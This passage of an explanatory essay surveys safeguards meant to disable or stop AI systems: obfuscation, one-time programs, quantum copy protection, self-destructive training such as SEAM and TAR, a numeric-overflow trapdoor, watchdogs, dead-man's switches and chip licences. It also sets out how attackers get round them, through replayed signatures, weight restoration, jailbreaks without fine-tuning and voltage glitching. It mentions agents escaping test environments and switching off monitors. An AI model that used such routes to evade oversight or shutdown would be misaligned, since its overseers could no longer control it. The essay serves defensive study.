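Attackers who need to read a protected program can now get help from AI. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that analyse programs without their source code, including a system built for heavily obfuscated programs. Defeating hidden checks mainly takes skilled labour, so the checks will probably deter fewer attackers as these tools improve.

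### Hiding how the program works

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. If it worked perfectly, an attacker could run a program containing an erase routine but never find and remove the routine.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general. A perfectly obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by only giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. The researchers constructed programs that no obfuscator can turn into virtual black boxes.

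The main trick is to write a program that reveals a secret when given a working copy of itself. Anyone who has the program, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and learn the secret. Someone who can only send it inputs has no copy to send and can't efficiently guess one. In an essay on the result, Barak explains that obfuscation can't always achieve even the more modest goal of hiding source code. A hacker can reconstruct the source code of some programs from any obfuscated version, even though those programs are hard to learn from their behaviour.

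These programs are contrived, and the proof doesn't show that anyone can unscramble a particular useful program, such as one that runs an AI model. It also leaves room for weaker definitions of obfuscation. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, and someone obfuscates one of them, nobody should be able to tell which one it was. In 2020, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, showed how to achieve this using four assumptions about the difficulty of well-studied mathematical problems. Earlier constructions had relied on heuristics or new assumptions, and researchers had broken many of them.

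It is still a theoretical result. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew with about the eleventh power of the original's size, later improved to the fifth power. At the fifth power, doubling a program's size makes the obfuscated version 32 times as large. Newer methods are far more efficient, but *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), which introduced one of them, still describes iO as "far from practical". The 2026 roadmap for a related project, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a target of obfuscating a program that takes at least 64 bits of input, which is eight characters of text, while people routinely give AI models thousands of words.

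Companies sell practical obfuscators, but without comparable proofs of security. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020), Sahai said that those released by then were "ludicrously broken", typically within hours.

The mathematical assumptions behind iO could fail as well. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call it an open question whether any form of iO can withstand quantum computers, and say that many of the assumptions behind the current candidates are known to be false. In late 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said AI companies were holding back one or more major discoveries in cryptography, according to UNN's *AI laboratories may be sitting on "bombshell" revelations capable of triggering chaos*. Such a discovery might break one of these assumptions or prove it, but the copying argument doesn't depend on any of them.

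Even perfect obfuscation doesn't prevent copying. An obfuscated program is still a string of bits, and each copy runs as well as the original. Suppose a developer hides an expiry date so well that nobody can find or remove it. Someone who steals a copy can still set the computer's clock to an earlier date. If the program requires a signed date from the developer's server, the thief can record one valid reply and play it back forever. The program could send the server a new random number to sign each time, but it has to get its random numbers from the thief's machine, so he can supply the same number again and replay the recorded reply.

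Obfuscation could achieve more if the program required the server's signature on each new question. The thief then couldn't reuse an old signature for a new question or remove the check. But the protection would depend on a signing key that the thief doesn't have, and not only on software on his machine.

### Keeping part of the system on a server

An attacker can copy only the bits he has. If the owner keeps some of them on a server, an attacker who takes everything on the local machine still has an incomplete system, and the owner can disable it by deleting the part on the server.

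How well a required connection to a server protects a model depends on what the server does. If it only confirms that the user may run the program, an attacker can remove the check or fake the answer. If it sends a decryption key, the attacker can save the key or the decrypted weights and no longer need the server. The arrangement works best if the server does part of the computing. A developer might put most of a model's layers on a customer's machine and run the last few on its own, so that every answer needs both. An attacker who controlled the customer's machine would never receive the remaining weights, but might train a replacement for them if the missing part is small, especially with many recorded inputs and outputs from the server.

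This makes honest users depend on a server they don't control. After the 2026 bypasses, HotHardware relayed a claim that Denuvo and the publisher 2K might require some games to contact a server every 14 days. If the company closes the server or it breaks down, people can lose access to games they have bought. The same problem would be more serious for a hospital that relied on an AI model running partly on a remote server.

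Developers also can't apply the method to a model after its release, because anyone who has downloaded a complete open-weight model already has everything needed to run it. A developer could withhold part of the next model, but that model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

### Programs that run only once

Cryptographers have asked how little hardware a program would need to destroy itself reliably. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed programs that "self destruct" after a user runs them on one input of his choice. The user learns the output for that input and nothing else about the program. They say that software alone clearly can't do this, because a user can always copy it and run the copy on another input.

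They therefore add a simple device called a one-time memory, which holds two keys. The user enters 0 or 1 and receives the matching key. The device then stops answering requests, so the other key can never be retrieved.

Suppose a program reveals a secret message if the user enters the right four-digit PIN. A PIN can be written as 14 bits, so in a simplified version the program comes with 14 devices, one for each bit. The software is a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the original program that breaks the calculation into tiny steps and encrypts each one. The 14 keys for a particular PIN unlock only the steps for that PIN. Once the user has entered 1234, he has the keys for 1234, but every other PIN needs at least one key he can no longer get. He can copy the software, but every copy will let him try only 1234.

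The devices don't compute anything, and they need little protection. Goldwasser and colleagues allow an attacker to read any part of the memory that the device has already used. They assume only that the unused key doesn't leak and that nobody can reset the single bit that records whether the device has been used. They considered a fully shielded processor but rejected it as too complex and too likely to leak its secret key while computing.

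Even this modest hardware isn't available, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in a blog post, *One-Time Programs* (2022). He and his colleagues instead tried to build one-time programs from the security hardware already in phones and cloud services.

For a large AI model, the software would be a bigger obstacle than the devices, because each run needs a newly garbled program. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and uses each in one multiplication to produce the next piece of a word. If a multiplication takes about 100 encrypted steps of 32 bytes each, the garbled program for that one piece would occupy

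10¹¹ × 100 × 32 = 3.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or 320 terabytes. That is 160 times the size of the two-terabyte weights file in the earlier examples.

### Data and programs that nobody can copy

The argument's first premise is that programs and data are strings of bits. That is true of every AI model in use, but quantum physics allows information to take a form that no general method can copy. Cryptographers have used this to design two kinds of protection.

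Certified deletion lets someone prove that he has deleted encrypted data. This is impossible with ordinary data, since he may have kept a copy. Broadbent and Islam (2019) compare the problem to returning a locked safe in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can't read its contents, even if he gets the key later. Their scheme gives encrypted data the same property.

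It uses qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. The sender can write a 0 or 1 into a qubit in either of two ways, and the recipient can read it reliably only with the matching kind of measurement. The other kind gives a random result and destroys the original value. The sender writes some qubits one way and uses their values to scramble the message. She writes the rest the other way, as a test, and doesn't reveal which are which.

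To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the way that suits the test qubits and sends back the results. This destroys the values needed to unscramble the message. The sender checks that the results for the test qubits are right. If the recipient had measured every qubit in the way that preserves the message, each test qubit's result would have had only a 50% chance of being right. With 100 test qubits, the chance of passing a check that allowed no errors would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The actual scheme tolerates some noise in the equipment.

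Broadbent and Islam's devices only have to prepare and measure single qubits, which they say is feasible with current technology. Later work made the idea more flexible:

- *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extended it to public-key encryption and to senders who use only ordinary communication.
- *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) discusses versions that allow computing on data while they stay encrypted.
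- *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) includes a method that lets anyone check the proof of deletion, which Broadbent and Islam had left as an open problem.

But the basic scheme works only if the recipient gets the key after proving deletion. A recipient who has the key and the qubits at the same time can read the message and still produce a valid proof. A company could therefore use certified deletion for a backup that someone else stores but can't open. It wouldn't help with a model that someone is running in the usual way, because the decrypted weights are ordinary bits that they can copy. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but with these schemes it would take a quantum computer able to run the model.

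The other kind, quantum copy protection, applies to programs that people do run. According to *Less is More* (2025), Aaronson was the first to define it. The developer turns a program into a quantum state that a user can run but can't split into two working programs. A user who destroys or returns that state can no longer run the program.

Researchers have shown that this is possible for some cryptographic functions, but the more general results have important conditions. *More is Less* (2026) proves security for a broad class of programs in an idealised model where everyone can use certain perfect black boxes, and its version without those black boxes is only heuristic. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) removes one assumption from another approach, but that approach still needs a quantum form of obfuscation.

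Copy protection also can't work if users can learn what a program does from its answers, because they could then write their own version. The proof in *More is Less* therefore covers only "unlearnable" functions. AI models may not be unlearnable, since distillation can reproduce at least some of a model's abilities from its answers.

Neither kind of protection can be added to existing weights files. Those files are ordinary bits, and making a quantum version of a model would not affect the copies already on other people's drives.

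### The condition for a guarantee

A developer can guarantee that a system will erase itself only if running it requires something the attacker can't copy. This could be an unused key in a one-time memory or the part of a model that stays on a server. If the developer destroys it, every copy of the rest of the system becomes useless.

The system must also need that thing every time it runs, so a key in a tamper-responding chip meets this condition only while the key and the decrypted weights stay inside the protected hardware.

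## Models trained to fail when their weights are altered

The developer of an open-weight model cannot disable released copies by destroying a key or switching off a server, so some researchers have tried to build a safeguard into the weights. People can use and fine-tune these self-destructive models for ordinary purposes, but the models are designed to break if someone fine-tunes them for harmful ones.

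A weights file contains no instructions, so the failure has to come from the values that training gives the weights. Changing those values in a way that makes the model more dangerous also damages its other abilities.

Harmful fine-tuning is cheap without such protection. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

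### Making harmful fine-tuning expensive

The idea comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), first circulated in 2022. Meta had tried to restrict its Llama model to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights online. Henderson and colleagues concluded that attackers would eventually get most models' weights, and that developers needed a last layer of defence in the weights themselves.

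"Self-Destructing Models" describes a training method meant to make misuse harder, though not impossible. The goal is for harmful fine-tuning to require so much data or computing power that an attacker would do as well to train a new model from scratch. During training, the method repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights the attack starts from so that it works poorly. In a small experiment with an early type of language model, this largely prevented fine-tuning the model to identify people's gender, while the model could still classify their professions. Simpler training that didn't simulate the attack hardly increased the data or computing power an attacker would need.

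*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to Llama-3-8B, a chat model with eight billion weights. In each round, the method, called TAR, simulates 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how dangerous the result is, and changes the original weights to make the next simulated attack less successful.

The method's success depended heavily on what it measured. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's errors, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, eventually hindering the simulated attacker at every step.

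Researchers tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Across as many as 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, and the best of the other methods tested averaged 61.3%. On the chemical and cyber questions, the TAR model stayed within four points of guessing. But its accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a model that most people would use harmlessly.

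TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, requests designed to get around the model's safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and the protected models produced less fluent text.

TAR is a form of tamper resistance because it is meant to make the attack fail while leaving the model working. SEAM, a method Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant to ensure that a failed attack also ruins the model.

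### How SEAM turns an attack against the model

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a set of example answers. The training program computes the gradient, a list with one number for each weight that shows how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

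An attacker uses this process to reduce the loss on harmful answers. SEAM prepares the model so that each of his steps increases the loss on ordinary answers. It does this by minimising a loss of its own with three terms:

L = L(unlearning) + α × L(utility) + β × L(self-destruct)

The numbers α and β set how much weight each term gets. Wang and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0.01.

The self-destruct term compares two gradients. Call the gradient for harmful answers **a** and the gradient for ordinary, benign answers **b**. The term is their cosine similarity:

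L(self-destruct) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity between the gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, so minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions.

Suppose a model has only two weights, its harmful gradient is (1, 0) and its benign gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). The effects on the two losses are approximately:

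- harmful loss: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.1
- benign loss: (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

The step makes the model better at harmful answers and worse at everything else by almost as much. If the benign gradient had been (0, 1), at right angles to the harmful one, the same step would have left the benign loss unchanged.

A short attack might not do enough damage to ruin the model. The unlearning term lengthens the attack by making the model worse at harmful answers from the start:

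L(unlearning) = −(loss on harmful answers)

In the example, an attacker who needs to reduce the harmful loss by 0.5 takes five steps and adds 0.4 to the benign loss. If unlearning doubles the required reduction to 1, the attacker takes ten steps and adds 0.8. This assumes the gradients stay the same, which they don't in a real model.

Pushing the harmful loss up without limit could wreck the model before anyone attacks it. Wang and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of that loss, which grows more slowly, and add the utility term:

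L(utility) = loss on refusals of harmful requests

The refusals came from another model, GPT-4o, which was given the harmful requests. Training on them gives the model a sensible response to use in place of the harmful answers it is unlearning.

The researchers confirmed what each term does by removing them one at a time. Without the utility term, the model's general abilities fell to near the level of guessing before any attack. Without unlearning, attacks did less damage, and without the self-destruct term they did hardly any. When the researchers made β a hundred times smaller, a strong attack produced a model that was both harmful and still capable.

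Minimising the self-destruct term exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires calculating how the gradients change as the weights change. For seven billion weights, a full table of those changes would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM instead estimates their effect by moving the weights very slightly, computing the gradients again and taking the difference. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error, but movements that were much too small or too large either harmed the model before any attack or weakened the self-destruct effect.

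### What happened when researchers attacked it

Wang and colleagues mainly tested Llama2-7b, a chat model with seven billion weights. They trained it with SEAM for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples. Its average score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was 51.6 before this training and 50.8 after.

They then fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 new harmful examples for 250 steps. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to make the attack weaker or stronger. A classifier gave each model a harmfulness score from 0 to 100 based on its answers to dangerous questions. Before the attack, both the ordinary and the protected model scored 5. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions.

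| Learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, ordinary model | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became very harmful and lost almost none of its ability. The protected model didn't become harmful in any of these attacks. After a fairly weak one, it still wrote fluently and refused dangerous requests. After the two strongest, its general score was below 30, close to guessing, and its answers consisted of words like "to", "the" and "a" mixed with punctuation.

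Taking many small steps didn't help the attacker either. At one-twentieth of the lowest learning rate in the table, the protected model was still usable after 12,500 steps but had collapsed by 50,000.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 and its general score is above 30. No attack in their main comparison compromised a protected model, but some in their additional results did. After one attack, a protected Llama 3 model with three billion weights had a harmfulness score of 17.5 and a general score of 40.4. After another, a protected model with eight billion weights scored 12.6 and 35.5. Both harmfulness scores are far below those of the unprotected versions, which were nearly 80, but they suggest that an attacker can sometimes find settings that weaken a model's refusals without making it collapse.

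Before any attack, SEAM also lowered the eight-billion-weight model's general score from 61.5 to 55.2, while Llama2-7b's fell by less than one point.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM needs a set of benign examples representing the abilities that should fail under attack, although they got similar results when they replaced their general examples with mathematics problems. They tried several attacks designed to get around SEAM but say that others need study, particularly attacks aimed at one harmful task that preserve the model's abilities. They also lacked the computing power to test very large models.

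### Harmless and mixed fine-tuning

A false trigger occurs when harmless fine-tuning makes a protected model collapse, for example when a hospital trains it to write discharge notes. Wang and colleagues found no false triggers when they fine-tuned the ordinary and protected versions of Llama2-7b for four harmless tasks. The two versions produced similar results.

| Task | Ordinary model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
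| Judging whether a review is positive | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following general instructions | 40.4 | 43.7 |

They also fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless (asking how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example). The model's general score rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%. It still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

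These results are encouraging, but the tasks were fairly easy to tell apart from the harmful training data. A security company that fine-tunes a model on real malware to help its analysts would be a harder case. Its examples might closely resemble an attacker's, and SEAM responds to the direction in which training moves the weights, regardless of the purpose of the training.

Wang and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into benign ones. When 20% of the data were harmful, the ordinary model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6, but the protected model's only to 9.5. The protected model's general score was 50.8, so it hadn't collapsed.

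The two-weight example shows how this can happen. With one harmful example for every four benign ones, the combined gradient is

0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.44, 0.48).

A step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes the weights by (0.044, −0.048). This raises the harmful loss by 0.044 and lowers the benign loss by about 0.064, so the model gets worse at harmful tasks and better at ordinary ones. The benign examples outweigh the harmful ones because the two gradients oppose each other.

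In an independent test, however, SEAM made almost no difference. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on data that were 10% harmful. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of dangerous requests with SEAM and 76.6% without it.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Kuo and colleagues used a newer model, trained SEAM on different harmful data and went through the attack data 20 times. They don't report the attacked model's general abilities, but it probably hadn't collapsed, because a collapsed model produces gibberish, which a judge would be unlikely to count as a successful attack. The self-destruct mechanism therefore seems not to have triggered, which suggests that SEAM's protection depends heavily on how developers train it and which model they use.

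### Three other routes to collapse

*CTRAP* (2025) also makes harmful fine-tuning ruin a model, but it sets in advance how the model will fail. According to Wang and colleagues, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed piece of text. SEAM only makes the general loss rise, without specifying what the ruined model will write.

*SDD* (2025) trains a model to turn down harmful requests by giving well-written answers about something else, so a question about explosives might get a good paragraph on growing tomatoes. Harmful fine-tuning then has to push the model away from good answers, which is meant to reduce its general ability too. The developer applies this training before releasing the weights, and according to the paper, it doesn't affect users with harmless intentions.

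*Token Buncher* (2025) defends against attacks that use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. SEAM's attacker instead gives the model examples to imitate. *Token Buncher* reports that reinforcement learning removes safeguards more effectively than imitation and does less damage to the model's other abilities. Its defence makes the model's responses to harmful requests very uniform, so training has little variety to select from. It also adds a mechanism that introduces noise and ruins the model's abilities if someone tries such an attack.

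### A trap that stops the calculation

*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-destruct" for a different kind of safeguard. A harmful request normally triggers it, even if nobody has altered the weights, and the model's arithmetic then fails before the model can answer.

Computers store each number in a limited space, so every number format has a largest value, which is about 3.39 × 10³⁸ in the format many language models use. If a calculation produces anything larger, the computer records it as infinity. Later steps turn the infinity into an error value called "not a number", which leaves the program with no valid probabilities for choosing the next word. Depending on the software, the program then stops with an error or repeats a single symbol.

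Katz and colleagues cause this deliberately by changing a small part of the model:

1. They run 500 harmless and 260 harmful requests through the model and record its internal values, which are long lists of numbers.
2. They look for patterns that are strong in the lists for harmful requests but almost absent from the lists for harmless ones.
3. They add very large numbers to one component of the model so that these patterns produce enormous values there.

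The modified component normally multiplies pairs of values. If a harmful request makes both values in a pair about 3 × 10¹⁹, each is small enough to store, but their product, about 9 × 10³⁸, is too large. A harmless request hardly activates the planted numbers, so the calculation continues as usual.

Katz and colleagues tested ten models with between one billion and 14 billion weights. Across the models and four collections of harmful or manipulative requests, attacks succeeded on average about 20% of the time without the trapdoor and 6% with it. On one collection, the success rate with the trapdoor fell from 24% to zero for Qwen2.5-3B but rose from 13% to 18% for Llama-3.2-1B.

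The trapdoor also made some models refuse ordinary questions. Across four sets of such questions, the average rate of wrongful refusals rose from less than 1% to about 6%. Falcon3-7B had none, but Llama-3.2-3B refused 36 of 100 everyday questions about how physical objects behave, up from one.

Fine-tuning a model with the trapdoor failed at the first step in every test, because the huge planted numbers made the gradients undefined. This blocked fine-tuning on harmless data as well as harmful fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, that removes one of the main reasons to publish the weights.

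The trapdoor also doesn't protect against an informed attacker who has the weights. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the planted values are unusual enough to find and remove fairly easily. The trapdoor is therefore better suited to a model that a company runs itself, where users can send requests but can't edit the weights. They note that even those users might distrust a hidden trigger that resembles a backdoor. They also haven't tested compressed models, which store numbers in other formats.

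When the trapdoor fires, the program shuts down. The operator can restart it, and the model will answer the next harmless question normally.

### The attacker still has the original file

None of these methods erases anything. Even if SEAM works perfectly, an attacker ruins only a working copy of the model and still has the downloaded file.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a ruined model by fine-tuning it again, with 50 passes over 10,000 examples. This took 50 times as much computing as the attack but raised the general score only from 24.5 to 25.8 at best, about half its original level. They conclude that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model. That would matter to someone who had destroyed their only copy, but an attacker who has the original can replace the ruined file in a minute or so, since seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes.

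An attacker who has a copy of the original weights can restore them after a failed attack and try a different one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 50 attempts would give about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A phone can prevent repeated guessing by erasing itself after ten wrong passcodes, but a weights file can't keep a count of attempts, because restoring the original removes any trace of earlier ones.

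A self-destructive model therefore works more like a strong lock than like a device that erases its keys. It can make an attacker use more time and computing power, which is all that Henderson and colleagues set out to do. It may discourage someone who knows only one standard recipe. It is much less useful against a skilled group, and once one person succeeds, they can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

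### Attacks that involve no fine-tuning

SEAM damages a model only when someone trains it on harmful data. But an attacker often doesn't need to teach the model anything, since a large language model usually learns a good deal of dangerous information in its original training. Its safety training mainly teaches it to refuse to share that information. An attacker who can remove or avoid the refusals without fine-tuning doesn't trigger the collapse.

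Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with two simple, well-known attacks. On BeaverTails, a standard collection of harmful requests, the more effective attack raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against an eight-billion-weight Llama model with SEAM, from 5% to 26% against a model with TAR, and from 13% to 85% against the ordinary model. On AdvBench, another collection, the same attack succeeded on 96% of requests with SEAM and more than 60% with TAR.

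These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked, so they may overstate how well a single attempt would do. But when the researchers selected one version in advance, it still succeeded on 58% of the BeaverTails requests with SEAM. The attack also did little damage to the SEAM model, whose score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.0% to 61.5%.

Wang and colleagues had already found the same weakness in their own tests. An attack without fine-tuning succeeded 98% of the time on their protected Llama2-7b, compared with 99% on the ordinary model. Further training on 500 examples with more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%.

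Kuo and colleagues propose a different repair called ART, which trains a model to keep refusing even after the more effective of their two attacks. Developers can use it alone or add it to another safeguard. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the eight-billion-weight model. Its figures differ from the earlier ones because this test used a different judge.

| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning | Attack without fine-tuning |
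|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helps against the attack it was designed for, but on its own it does nothing against fine-tuning. Even the best combination, TAR and ART, fails against two-thirds of the attacks that involve no fine-tuning. ART can also make a model less helpful; used alone on a smaller model, it raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%.

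TAR did better in these tests, but it also lowered the model's score on the broad knowledge test. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. It may be safer partly because it has lost knowledge or become worse at using it.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards for open-weight models will have to remove harmful knowledge, because refusals only hide it. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent models from learning such knowledge. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

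The filter first searched each document for a list of suspicious terms. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small AI model, which checked whether the content was dangerous. More than 90% of documents passed the first check, so the process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every document that failed the first, about 8% of the main training data.

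The filtered models performed much worse on the chosen topics and as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that models with safeguards added after training could withstand less than a tenth as much. The attack on SEAM was far shorter, at 250 steps, but SEAM's tests measured many kinds of harmful answers, while these measured knowledge of one subject.

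Unlike a self-destructive model, a model trained on filtered data still lacks the dangerous knowledge when an attacker restores the original file. The attacker has to supply that knowledge himself, which takes data and expertise as well as computing power.

But developers can't filter out everything that someone might misuse. They can remove detailed facts about dangerous viruses, but any model that writes good letters can also write a threatening one. A filtered model would also be less useful to a vaccine researcher who needs the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning.

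## Systems that stop themselves without erasing anything

Erasing a key or ruining a model's weights is hard to undo. A milder safeguard, self-termination, stops the system but leaves its files and hardware intact. The system ends its own operation under a condition that its designers set in advance, without anyone giving the order at the time.

Suppose a company's AI model shuts itself down at three in the morning because it broke a rule. An engineer can read the records at eight, fix the problem and restart the model from the same files on the same hardware. If someone on the night shift had switched the model off instead, it would be in the same state, but a person would have made the decision and could have checked for a mistake first.

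Because restarting is easy, a designer can let a system stop itself on weaker evidence than would justify destroying a key. But stopping only limits what a running system can do, and it doesn't protect stolen weights.

### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a separate program or chip that observes a system and stops it when it breaks a rule. Suppose a company allows an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, to contact only three internal databases. The watchdog could work like this:

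1. All of the agent's network traffic passes through the watchdog.
2. The watchdog compares each destination with the list of three.
3. If the agent tries to reach any other address, the watchdog blocks the message and halts the agent.
4. The watchdog saves a record of the attempt, and a person decides whether to restart the agent.

The rule has to cover the harm, and this one doesn't cover an agent that deletes half the records in a permitted database. The watchdog also has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can run commands on its own machine might switch off a watchdog running there. Nvidia (2026) announced a hardware watchdog called Sentry in September, after agents at several AI companies had broken out of their test environments. Lacsina (2026) reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Sentry runs on a separate processor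 on the agent's only path to its model, and that Nvidia says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

A watchdog has to act in order to stop anything, so if it breaks down, the system may keep running.

### Dead-man's switches

A dead-man's switch avoids that problem by stopping a system when an expected signal fails to arrive. The name is familiar from railways, where a train's brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go of a handle or pedal. A computer can do the same in three steps:

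1. A trusted party sends the system a signal at regular intervals, say every hour.
2. The system checks that the signal is genuine and new, and resets a timer.
3. If the timer runs out before the next signal arrives, the system stops.

A dead-man's switch is useful for machines that have left their owner's control. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place if its holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. A chip with a dead-man's switch stops when it is cut off in this way.

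Replayed signals and false clocks can defeat a dead-man's switch, as they can a software expiry date. Designs for AI chips therefore require each signal to respond to a new random number generated inside the chip, and the chip can measure time by counting its own operations.

### Licences that hardware must renew

For an AI accelerator, the expected signal can be a licence, a small signed file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware might make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how this would work:

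1. When the chip starts, or has used up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence. The licence must carry the regulator's signature, name that particular chip and have a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip asks for one and does no other work.
3. If there is one, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
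4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days. An idle chip uses far fewer cycles, so an owner could save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

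An expired licence disables the whole chip, whereas a watchdog may stop only one program. But a new licence restores the chip with its data intact. O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder version in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

Licences can also force owners to install new rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest software version it will work with, so that an owner who refuses an update eventually can no longer use the chip. The licences can be sent over any channel, including a one-way link that lets data into a secure building but not out.

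In 2024 Petrie estimated that the firmware version could be ready within a year for chips with common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appeared to have. This version's weakness is that an attacker has to defeat only one mechanism, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage so that it accepts firmware that doesn't require a licence.

Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each one checks licences independently and controls a piece of circuitry the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

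Each block produces its own random number for the licensor to sign, so the chip has to send out about ten kilobytes of data each time. A one-way link into the building is therefore not enough, and the operator of an isolated data centre may worry that the outgoing data could also carry secrets out.

Manufacturers would have to include the blocks in new chips, which takes years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

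### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence limits how long a thief can use a stolen system, but makes it more likely that a connection failure will stop an honest operator. In the table, each licence lasts a fixed number of days, the operator renews it only when it runs out, and an outage begins at a random moment. The chance that a one-day outage stops the operator is therefore one divided by the length of the licence in days.

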